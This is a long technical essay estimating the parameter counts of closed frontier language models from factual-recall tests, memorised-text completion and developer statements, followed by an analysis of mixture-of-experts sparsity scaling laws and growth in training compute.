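Among MoE models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain only 41%. This is probably because questions on different subjects can use different experts, so a fact may be stored in an expert that most questions never use. Each answer uses only a small part of the model, but the score covers more than a thousand questions and therefore reflects what the whole model has stored.

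The gap between 67% and 41% overstates the evidence. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), two contributors to the forum LessWrong, point out in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the active sizes of the MoE models in Li's first version were mostly between 10B and 40B. That range is too narrow for active size to explain much variation. In that version, the median error was a factor of 1.69 when predicting active size and 1.49 when predicting total size, a difference of only 13%.

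How many facts a model stores also depends on what its developer chooses to train it on. A commenter on their post expects the method to underestimate the size of future models, because obscure facts have little commercial value and developers may prefer to use the weights for skills learned from synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Distillation should distort the estimates less. Another commenter asked whether the method would overestimate a distilled model's size, and the reply was that the model could still memorise only as much as a small model can.

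### Why refusals make Claude look small

For models run without reasoning, Li's line gives 892B parameters for Claude Opus 4.5, about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, 538B for Opus 4.7 and 236B for Opus 4.8. The last estimate is implausible next to the others. Anthropic could have shrunk its best model by a factor of more than 5 in two releases, but refusals may also explain the drop. The later versions decline to answer far more often, and the scoring treats a refusal as ignorance.

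An earlier pair of models shows how strong this effect can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier and scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 51.1%. Li's line would convert these scores to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, which differ by a factor of more than 20. The 90% interval does not account for this kind of error, because it is based on the scatter among open models, and Li left the models that refused most out of the calibration. He therefore treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

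Penalising wrong answers would raise the size estimates for models that refuse to answer relative to those that guess. Deducting two points for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. Both scoring methods fit the open models about equally well, so that fit doesn't show which method is right for the closed ones.

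### How the estimates changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, close to the size that Nesov's method gives for 2026. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, later wrote that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found two problems that changed the results.

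One was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, which pushed small models below zero on the hardest tiers because they guess a lot. The code reset those negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models and hardly affected large ones. The line relating score to size therefore became flatter, so the same lead in score corresponded to a much larger lead in size.

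Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li's July 2026 revision drops the penalty and gives an estimate in between.

| Model | First version | Sturb and LawrenceC | Revised version |
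|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7T | 1.5T | 4.7T |
| GPT-5 | 4.1T | 1.3T | 2.0T |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0T | 1.1T | 738B |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7T | 661B | 766B |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8T | 4.7T | 7.3T |

Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide which questions belong in the sixth tier, which inflates the model's 94% score on that tier. Li therefore leaves it out of the revision's main results and gives its estimated size of 7.3 trillion parameters only in an appendix.

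The lowest column is not necessarily the best, because without the reset to zero the method predicts the known sizes of open models less accurately. Its 90% interval also widens, from a factor of 3 in either direction to a factor of 5.7. A commenter argued that any scoring rule is arbitrary and that it makes little sense to call the less accurate one more correct. However, the first version put Kimi K2.5 at 3.1 trillion parameters, three times its true size, so it overestimated at least one model near the top of the range. Sturb and LawrenceC do not vouch for the 1.5 trillion figure, but offer it as evidence of how much the result depends on the method.

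Li's reply to them estimated GPT-5.5 at anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and calibration set. He concluded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models." The estimate in the reply was 7.6 trillion with no scoring penalty and all open models used for calibration, the approach he later adopted. The revision gives 4.7 trillion under the same approach. Li says cleaning the questions moved individual estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop must come from other changes, perhaps in the set of calibration models.

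One finding still held when Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis. Across the many variants they tried, newer open models never recalled noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size. If they had, estimates calibrated on older models would overstate the size of newer ones.

### Memorised text

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates a model's size by giving it a few words from a famous text, such as *Hamlet* or the United States Constitution, and asking for the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, and larger models memorize them better. This method avoids questions and refusals almost entirely.

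The test uses 37 famous texts and four obscure ones for comparison. Nikolić took passages of six lengths between 4 and 24 words from each text, at 100 random positions per length. Each model received every passage in five phrasings, which makes 123,000 queries per model. The results form a profile of 444 accuracy figures, half of them raw and half with the accuracy on obscure texts subtracted. A standard statistical technique then reduces the profile to one number, the weighted sum that best separates the models.

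For 19 dense open-weight models, that number predicts size well. When Nikolić left out one model at a time, every prediction was within a factor of 2. The method assumes that each text appeared about equally often in every model's training data. This has some support, because models from different developers give similar rankings of how easy famous texts are to continue (average rank correlation 0.91), though the rankings are much less similar for obscure texts (0.43).

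MoE models break the link between recall and size, because each prediction uses only part of the weights. Nikolić therefore reports only minimum sizes for them, using the higher of two figures:

- Half of the size that the fit to the dense models gives.
- The size of the largest dense model that the MoE model beats by a statistically significant margin over the 37 texts.

On 16 open MoE models, the minimum never exceeded the true size. It ranged from 11% of the true size for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (111B against 1 trillion) to 86% for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B (151B against 176B). Nikolić argues that an MoE model cannot look larger than its total size, but the fit gave 302B for WizardLM, and the minimum was below the true size only because it is half the fitted value.

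Among the closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 has a minimum of 433B parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 405B each, GPT-5.3 217B, and GPT-5.4 111B. Several results stop at 405B because the comparison set contains no larger dense model.

The open models MiMo-V2-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 all have a minimum of 111B, but their true sizes are 1 trillion, 400B and 424B parameters. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same minimum. Nikolić reads this as a sign that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger, but models with the same minimum can differ in size. If the minimum for GPT-5.4 is between 11% and 86% of its true size, as for the 16 open models, GPT-5.4 has between 130B and 1 trillion parameters. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.6 has between 500B and 3.9 trillion. These ranges only illustrate how loose the minimums are, because a closed model could be sparser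 than any of the 16.

### What Musk has said about xAI's models

Musk's figures for Grok are the only ones here that come from a developer. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each of those.

Later figures come from weaker sources that repeat posts on X. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces an April 2026 list of language models that xAI was reportedly training: two with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* attributes the list to Musk. Another post on the Band Protocol page gives 500 billion parameters for Grok 4.20.

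The models xAI released in 2026 were at the small end of that list. It launched Grok 4.5 in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk calling the model comparable to Anthropic's Opus but faster and cheaper. According to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, and Musk said in July that a 2-trillion-parameter successor had nearly finished its initial training. If these figures are right, Grok 4.5 is half the size of Grok 4.

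Musk had scheduled Grok 5 for early 2026, but it was still unreleased in August. By then he planned to release it before the end of the year, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on the blog of the vendor CometAPI. The figure of 6 trillion parameters remains a target until the model is out, though the delay doesn't show that the size has changed.

The statements are also a rare check on Li's method for closed models. His revision estimates about 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, while Musk's comparison implies 3 trillion for both. It estimates 689 billion for Grok 4.20, compared with a stated 500 billion. All three estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the stated or implied sizes, which is about the typical error for open models. However, three models from one company are a small sample, and the 500 billion figure comes only from a social-media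 post.

### Whether the largest models have 10 trillion parameters

The table combines estimates for models that at least two methods cover. The recall estimates for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from applying Li's formula to the models' scores.

| Model | Price and speed | Factual recall (90% interval) | Memorised text | Musk or posts on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200B | 390B (120B–1.2T) | at least 111B | – |
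| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.1T (334B–3.4T) | at least 111B | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.6T (503B–5.1T) | at least 433B | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 766B (240B–2.5T) | at least 405B | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 28B (9B–88B) | at least 49B | – |
| Grok 4 | – | 2.0T (619B–6.3T) | – | 3T |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 689B (215B–2.2T) | – | 500B |

The ranges overlap in every row, but ranges this wide overlap easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with an estimate below another method's minimum, probably because of refusals. The methods are less consistent about the models' relative sizes. Li's revision ranks GPT-4.1 above Claude Opus 4.6 (2.2 against 1.6 trillion), while Nikolić's minimum for Opus is four times as high as the one for GPT-4.1. The methods also give different estimates of how much OpenAI's models shrank after GPT-4. Erdil thought GPT-4o was an eighth of GPT-4's size, but the two models'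 recall scores of 65.4% and 68.6% imply that GPT-4 was only 1.6 times larger. GPT-4o may have stored more facts per parameter because it trained on more text.

The evidence suggests that the larger models in the table have between several hundred billion and a few trillion total parameters, the same range as the largest open-weight models. Even GPT-5.5, which has the highest estimate in Li's main results apart from its Pro version, could be smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

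This evidence neither confirms nor rules out that a model with 10 trillion parameters is on sale. In Li's revision, 10 trillion lies inside the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 but above the one for GPT-5. If his errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance of having at least 10 trillion parameters is about 14% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Claude Fable 5. Both figures are probably too low, because the line is an extrapolation at that size and refusals can hide part of what a model has stored. Nikolić's figures are minimums, so they can't rule out a large model.

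Li's questions also become less able to distinguish model sizes near 10 trillion parameters, where a typical model would score about 88%. The best models correctly answer up to 28% of the seventh tier, which contains the most obscure questions. A model that matched this and got every easier question right would score just under 90%, which corresponds to about 13 trillion parameters under the formula. Above that, only seventh-tier questions could still distinguish models by size, and Li says that some of the correct answers in this tier are lucky guesses.

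The 10-trillion-parameter entry on xAI's training list is the strongest sign that models of this size exist. It supports Nesov's claim that a developer can train such a model in 2026, but it doesn't show whether xAI will sell it. The largest models may also be newer than the tests. Nikolić's study dates from May 2026 and Li's revision from July, so neither covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, could serve as a calibration point, and the next recall estimates would then rely less on extrapolation.

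## How far adding inactive parameters improves a model

With the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov expects for a 2028 training run, his formula gives about 75 trillion total parameters at 8x sparsity and about 240 trillion at 30x. Whether a developer would build the larger model depends on how much the extra inactive parameters improve it.

### Adding experts and activating fewer of them

A developer can make a model sparser in two ways, which people often confuse when they claim that sparsity helps. The developer can add experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, which increases the total. Or they can keep the total fixed and activate fewer experts, so each token needs less computation and the same compute budget covers more text. In the experiments, adding experts almost always lowers the loss, while activating fewer helps only up to a point.

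Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, studied both. They trained MoE models with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the experts inactive, on budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, and extended the Chinchilla formula to fit the results:

L = 0.94 + 16,612/N^0.5962 + 5,456/D^0.3954 + 0.4598 × A^0.1666 + 17.26/(A^0.1603 × N^0.1595)

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and A the share of experts that are active. The fourth term shrinks as the model gets sparser, so it represents the benefit of sparsity. The last term represents the drawback. Its two exponents are nearly equal, so it depends on A × N, roughly the number of active parameters, and it grows when the model does less computation per token.

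Suppose a model has 1 billion active parameters and a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, enough for 167 billion tokens. With the same computation in each case, the formula gives a loss of 2.30 if the model is dense, 2.12 if it has 8 billion total parameters, and 2.04 if it has 32 billion. Each extra parameter helps less than the one before, but the loss keeps falling within the tested range.

The result is different if the total stays at 8 billion parameters and only the active share changes:

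| Active parameters | Share active | Tokens at 10²¹ FLOP | Loss at 10²¹ FLOP | Loss at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | all | 21B | 2.33 | 2.06 |
| 2B | 1 in 4 | 83B | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| 1B | 1 in 8 | 167B | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| 500M | 1 in 16 | 333B | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| 250M | 1 in 32 | 667B | 2.13 | 2.06 |

At 10²¹ FLOP, the best model activates about one parameter in 16. At ten times that budget, which is beyond the range of the experiments, the best share of active parameters rises to between one in eight and one in four. A developer with more compute can already train on plenty of text, and gains more from extra computation per token. The analysis by Abnar and colleagues shows the same shift, although the summary in their discussion states the opposite.

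Ludziejewski and colleagues found this pattern too. For a model that has to fit on one 80 GB chip, the best choice under their scaling law is at least 32 experts at 10²¹ FLOP, 16 at 10²², 8 at 10²³ and a dense model at 10²⁴. They also tested the fixed-total case by training models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute. The versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one and needed 36% and 61% less computation per token.

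The case of adding experts matters more for 2028, because Nesov expects the racks to have spare memory. The fixed-total case applies to developers whose servers have no memory left.

### What sparsity is worth in compute

A compute multiplier measures the benefit of sparsity by how many times as much training compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. Nesov estimates a multiplier of 3x for a model with 8x sparsity and 6x for one with 30x sparsity.

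His source appears to be *Parameters vs FLOPs*, since the date and the charts he refers to match. The paper's text contains neither multiplier. Nesov read them off charts of loss against sparsity and model size, and had to interpolate between the sparsity levels that Abnar and colleagues trained, the nearest of which are 4x, 10x, 20x and 50x. Their fitted formula implies larger multipliers than his, about 5x and 13x at 10²¹ FLOP, but the formula is less reliable for very sparse models. It explains 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% among the held-out models, which had 98% of their experts inactive.

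Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the multiplier itself. At Ant Group, they trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. For the main experiment, they kept the computation per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, on budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The sparsest setting, with 0.8% of experts active, had the lowest loss at every budget. For experts of the size they found best, their fitted law simplifies to:

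multiplier = 1/(A + 0.0163)^k, where k = 0.0761 × log₁₀(C) − 1.042

A is again the active share of experts and C the training compute. (Their formula does not specify the base of each logarithm. This reading gives 6.9x for the case in which they predict slightly more than 7x.) The results are close to Nesov's figures at 10²² FLOP:

| Active experts | Nesov | Law at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Law at 10²² FLOP | Law at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
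|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3x | 2.7x | 3.4x | 9x |
| 1 in 30 | 6x | 4.7x | 6.7x | 28x |
| 1 in 128 | – | 6.8x | 10.5x | 63x |

The last column extends the law far beyond its data and mainly shows how steeply it rises with compute.

Tian and colleagues then tested their prediction at a larger scale by comparing an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. This is good evidence for a multiplier of about 7x at that scale, although it comes from a single pair of models.

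The constant 0.0163 in the law would limit the multiplier to about 13x at 10²² FLOP, however many experts a developer added. Going from one active expert in 30 to one in 128 already requires four times as many experts for a gain of 1.6x.

Moonshot's experiments for Kimi K2, which added inactive experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed, suggest a smaller benefit. To reach the same validation loss as a model with one active expert in 48, a model with one in 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute, and a model with one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much. Going from one in 8 to one in 32 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5, whereas Nesov's figures and the law of Tian and colleagues both give about 2 for nearly the same step. In Nesov's projection, the move from 8x to 30x in 2028 triples the number of weights. This would improve the model as much as multiplying the training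 compute by perhaps 1.5 to 2, if the multipliers measured in small models still hold.

These studies measure sparsity by the share of experts that are active, while Nesov measures it by the share of parameters. The test model of Tian and colleagues activates about one in 30 of its experts but one in 21 of its parameters. A model with 30x sparsity in parameters would therefore activate fewer than one in 30 of its experts, so Nesov's 6x may be slightly too low.

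### Whether the benefit lasts at larger scale

By the formulas in the earliest large study, adding inactive parameters would not improve the models in Nesov's projection. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) covers 168 models trained at DeepMind with three kinds of router, 2 to 512 experts and up to 200 billion total parameters. Adding experts improved the models at every size, but the improvement shrank as the number of active parameters grew. By the formula for the best router, 64 experts make a model with 1 billion active parameters as good as a dense model with about 3 billion, and a model with 100 billion as good as a dense model with about 150 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters for that router and at about 85 billion for the other two. Nesov's model for 2026 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, and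 his model for 2028 has 7.9 trillion.

The cutoff probably results from the design of the experiment, in which every model trained on 130 billion tokens regardless of size. At 937 billion parameters, that is 0.14 tokens per parameter, so little text that hardly any model of that size could make use of extra experts. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for this amount of text and expected the cutoff to rise with more text. Tian and colleagues increased the text along with the compute and saw no such decline. They explain that the best MoE model for a given compute budget is smaller and trains on more tokens than the best dense model, so a fixed dataset puts the MoE model at a disadvantage.

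Later studies disagree about how the benefit changes with compute, but none supports a cutoff like the one from 2022. Abnar and colleagues saw no significant change between their smallest and largest budgets. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), concludes that adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, which would make the multiplier roughly the same at every scale. In the law of Tian and colleagues, the exponent k rises with compute, so their multiplier for one active expert in 30 grows from 4.7x to 28x in the table. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the formula of Abnar and colleagues to new training runs and again found that more sparsity lowers the loss at all five budgets tested.

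All of these studies used far less compute than the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP projected for a 2028 run. The largest budget in Abnar and colleagues' study is 7.3 orders of magnitude lower, and the largest in Tian and colleagues' main experiments is 7.8 lower. Even the larger model that Tian and colleagues tested, at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, is 6.6 orders short. A drift in the multiplier too small to detect over one or two orders of magnitude could double the multiplier or eliminate it over seven.

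Released models are closer to the 2028 figure, but DeepSeek-V3's training run, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is still 3.8 orders of magnitude below it. The run shows that a model with 18x sparsity can train stably and perform well at that scale. Measuring the multiplier would require a dense model of equal quality for comparison, which would take five times as much compute to train if the multiplier is 5x.

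### Factual recall and reasoning

A lower loss improves some abilities more than others. Extra experts most directly improve factual recall, which fits the finding that scores on Li's obscure questions follow total parameters more closely than active ones. Reasoning uses the active parameters repeatedly on the same problem, and inactive experts add nothing to the computation in each step.

When Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss, sparse and dense ones performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and world knowledge. The sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a given passage. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token, but they did not establish the cause. They also cite work by Jelassi and colleagues from 2024, in which adding experts kept improving memorisation,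 while reasoning levelled off below that of dense models with the same total size.

The comparison by Tian and colleagues is less clear-cut:

| Benchmark | Dense, 6.1B | MoE, 0.85B active |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval (logic) | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 51.1 | 53.1 |
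| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |

The MoE model falls furthest behind on BBH, a reasoning test, but it scores higher on two other reasoning tests, so this pair of models doesn't show a general weakness in reasoning. Still, the 12-point gap on BBH is hard to dismiss when the two models have almost the same loss.

A sparse model can make up for some of the missing computation by writing out more steps before it answers. Abnar and colleagues prompted several Qwen1.5 models to solve school mathematics problems with answers of different lengths. The one MoE model gained more accuracy per extra word than they would have expected from dense models with the same number of active parameters. Current models routinely write long chains of reasoning, so the disadvantage of sparse models may be smaller in practice than tests with short answers suggest. However, longer answers use some of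 the computation that sparsity saved.

### Scarce text and the cost of routing

All the scaling experiments assume that a developer has enough text. Nesov expects the text needed per active parameter to rise with sparsity by the same 3x and 6x as the compute multiplier. The best configurations calculated by Ludziejewski and colleagues match this closely at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the increase shrinks as the budget grows:

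| Training budget | Increase with 8 experts | Increase with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.3x | 4.0x |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.7x | 2.4x |

The law of Tian and colleagues implies the opposite trend. For models with about one expert in 13 active, the best ratio of text to computation per token rises from 2.4 times the dense-model value at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.2 times at 10²² FLOP. The studies used different data, expert sizes and training settings, and it is unclear which trend would continue.

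The disagreement only slightly changes the size of Nesov's 2028 model. If the increase at 30x sparsity were 2.4x instead of 6x, the model would grow by about a quarter, to roughly 300 trillion parameters.

Scarce text has a larger effect on how much sparsity helps. In Nesov's projection, the 2028 model sees about 420 trillion tokens, counting repetitions, or 53 per active parameter. That is less than a quarter of the number he considers best for its sparsity. Clark and colleagues showed that the benefit of experts falls when active size grows and the amount of text does not. Ludziejewski and colleagues include this pattern in their law, in which the benefit also grows with more text at a fixed size. The 2028 model's shortage of text is far less extreme than in the 2022 experiments, but it is a move in that direction.

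Nesov makes a rough allowance for the shortage of text. His 2028 model has 15 times the training compute of his 2026 model, and moving to 30x sparsity would double that advantage to 30x. He guesses that about 20x remains after the shortage. If the whole reduction came out of the benefit from sparsity, three times as many weights would bring a gain of about 1.3x. He does not say how much of the loss comes from the sparsity and how much from repeating text, but the case for 30x sparsity is clearly weaker if text is as scarce as he assumes.

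These multipliers count only arithmetic, so they omit several drawbacks of routing. Each expert learns from a fraction of the tokens in a training batch, so MoE models need larger batches than dense ones. Tian and colleagues also found that the loss rises again when experts become too small. When the router spread tokens unevenly, the loss began rising at a larger expert size and the model got worse overall. More experts also mean more traffic between chips. Moonshot's researchers found that the loss was still falling at one active expert in 48, but they chose that level for Kimi K2 because further sparsity would have complicated the infrastructure. Larger scale-up systems ease this problem, so the practical limit on sparsity in 2028 could be higher than the one Moonshot faced in 2025.

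### Lookup tables and looped layers

A different design could raise or lower a parameter count without a matching change in what the model can do. Engram, which DeepSeek published in January 2026, adds large lookup tables to some layers. The last two or three tokens determine which entries the model reads, so the lookup needs no router and almost no extra arithmetic. Because this choice depends only on the text, the system can fetch the entries from ordinary server memory before the layer uses them. DeepSeek reports that a 100-billion-parameter table held in that memory slowed generation by less than 3%.

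A table can usefully replace only some of the experts. DeepSeek moved part of the inactive parameters from experts to a table while keeping total parameters and computation constant. The loss was lowest when the table held about a fifth to a quarter of the inactive parameters, and it rose when the table held much more. A table stores fixed associations between short phrases and vectors, whereas an expert processes the output of the earlier layers.

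Such tables could make total counts almost meaningless as a measure of scale. If DeepSeek attached a table of 10 trillion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, the model would have 10.7 trillion total parameters, close to four times as many as Kimi K3, and a sparsity factor of almost 290x. It would still use only as much computation as a model with 37 billion active parameters. Nesov's serving limits would not apply to the table, because they are based on storing all weights in HBM. Anyone who forecasts total parameters for 2028 therefore has to state whether lookup tables count.

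Looped models do the opposite and add computation without adding parameters, by sending each token through the same layers several times. Abnar and colleagues call this negative sparsity and suggest it as a subject for future work. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters that runs all its layers twice needs as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary dense model with 2 trillion. N in the rule C ≈ 6ND must then include each parameter once per pass. For a given training budget, a looped model must therefore have fewer parameters or train on less text.

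Looping also lowers the serving limit, since the chips have to read the weights again on every pass. In Nesov's calculation, an ordinary model can be spread across up to four Rubin Ultra racks and still run at his target speed. If the model runs its layers twice, it can use only two racks, and the limit falls from 442 to 221 trillion parameters, slightly below the 240 trillion he projects for 2028. If looped models become standard, the largest models could have far fewer parameters than he expects and still do as much computation.

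### Why Chinese models are so sparse

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have sparsity factors of 32x and 33x, about four times the 8x that Nesov assumes for the leading closed models of 2026. All developers may be moving toward sparsity this high, or it may be how companies with limited compute and small servers get the most out of their hardware.

The experiments support a general trend, because adding inactive experts lowered the loss at every budget tested. Researchers at Tencent and the University of Macau ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and found that the best share of parameters to activate falls as the total grows. If this continues, a model with tens of trillions of parameters should activate a smaller share of them than Kimi K2 does. The trend may have appeared first in Chinese models only because their developers publish their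 designs.

Nesov favours the other explanation, that these developers fill small servers with inactive experts because they lack compute. The formula of Abnar and colleagues fits this surprisingly well. For a total of 1.04 trillion parameters and Kimi K2's training compute of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives a best active share of about one in 29, close to the one in 32 that Moonshot chose. With the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov assumes for a leading developer in 2026, the best share for the same total would be about one in 14. Both compute figures are thousands of times or more above the range tested in the experiments behind the formula, so the fit could be luck.

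Kimi K3 fits this explanation only partly. Its sparsity factor fell to 27x because Moonshot enlarged the always-active parts of the model, even though the experts became sparser.

Models from other countries are evidence against an explanation that applies only to Chinese developers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has a sparsity factor of 24x and its Muse Spark Open has 19x, although Meta can afford far more compute than Moonshot. Mistral's Large 4 has 21x. These values are lower than those of Kimi K2 and V4-Pro, which fits Nesov's account in Meta's case, but they are more than twice his 8x. Meta and Mistral may have faced a similar limit on total size, because customers have to be able to run an open-weight model on their own servers. Closed models don't have that limit, but none of their developers has published a sparsity factor.

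The two explanations lead to similar expectations for 2028. If the Chinese models show a general trend, other developers will reach 30x regardless of their hardware. If their sparsity is an adaptation to limited compute, a developer with more compute would activate more of its parameters on the same servers. But Nesov expects the 2028 racks to remove those servers' limit on total size, which would make adding experts useful again, so he uses 30x for 2028 even though he doesn't think the Chinese models are an example for larger developers to follow. Under either explanation, a shortage of text is a stronger reason than a shortage of memory to expect a factor below 30x.

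## Whether training compute and data will push sizes up

A model's active parameter count depends on how much compute a developer puts into one pretraining run and how much text is available for it. Nesov expects the compute of the largest run to grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, a factor of 15 in two years, or 3.9x a year.

### How fast training runs have grown

Nesov's rate is slightly below the historical one. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. That is 25x over two years, with a range of 16x to 36x. His figure for 2028 is also only about a third of what the trend implies. As of July 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4 from a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x a year, training compute would grow from there to about 6 × 10²⁸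 FLOP in mid-2028.

The trend is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Part of the growth also came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x a year, or 13x over two years.

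Nesov assumes that every training run lasts three months, so all the growth in his projection comes from more and faster chips. He projects that training compute will grow 3.9x a year, slightly faster than the 3.6x a year that chips and their use have contributed in the past. But a developer that trained for nine months could reach three times his projected compute with the same chips.

### How much compute the laboratories have

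The laboratories' total compute has grown about as fast as their training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates it in H100 equivalents, which convert every chip into Nvidia H100s by its peak speed at 8 bits:

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74M | 4.5x | 1.25M–2.19M |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58M | 3.8x | 1.01M–2.55M |
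| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19M | 5.7x | 0.84M–1.72M |

OpenAI's figures are the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, which is consistent with the 10 GW that Nesov expects a leading developer to have by the end of that year.

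One planned site would be enough for Nesov's 2028 run, which needs the equivalent of about 3 million H100s for three months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The largest known site today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, more than Nesov assumes for 2027. Neither site's owner is likely to devote all of it to one run, but existing plans include enough hardware for his projection.

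Growth at this pace becomes harder once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling it every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. On these assumptions, the limit would mostly apply after 2028.

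### How much of that compute goes to one run

Laboratories use most of their compute for work other than the final training of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. MiniMax's share is uncertain because it includes a video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they did not release.

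AI companies use compute to serve users as well as to do research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Its final training runs that year cost roughly $500 million, or about 7% of that amount.

Nesov assumes that one training run in 2028 will use 3 GW of a company's 10 GW for three months. That is 7.5% of the year's capacity if the company has 10 GW all year, or about 6% if capacity grows to 17 GW by December, as he expects. Both shares are close to OpenAI's 7% for 2024, but OpenAI's figure covers all the models it released that year, while Nesov's is for the pretraining of just one.

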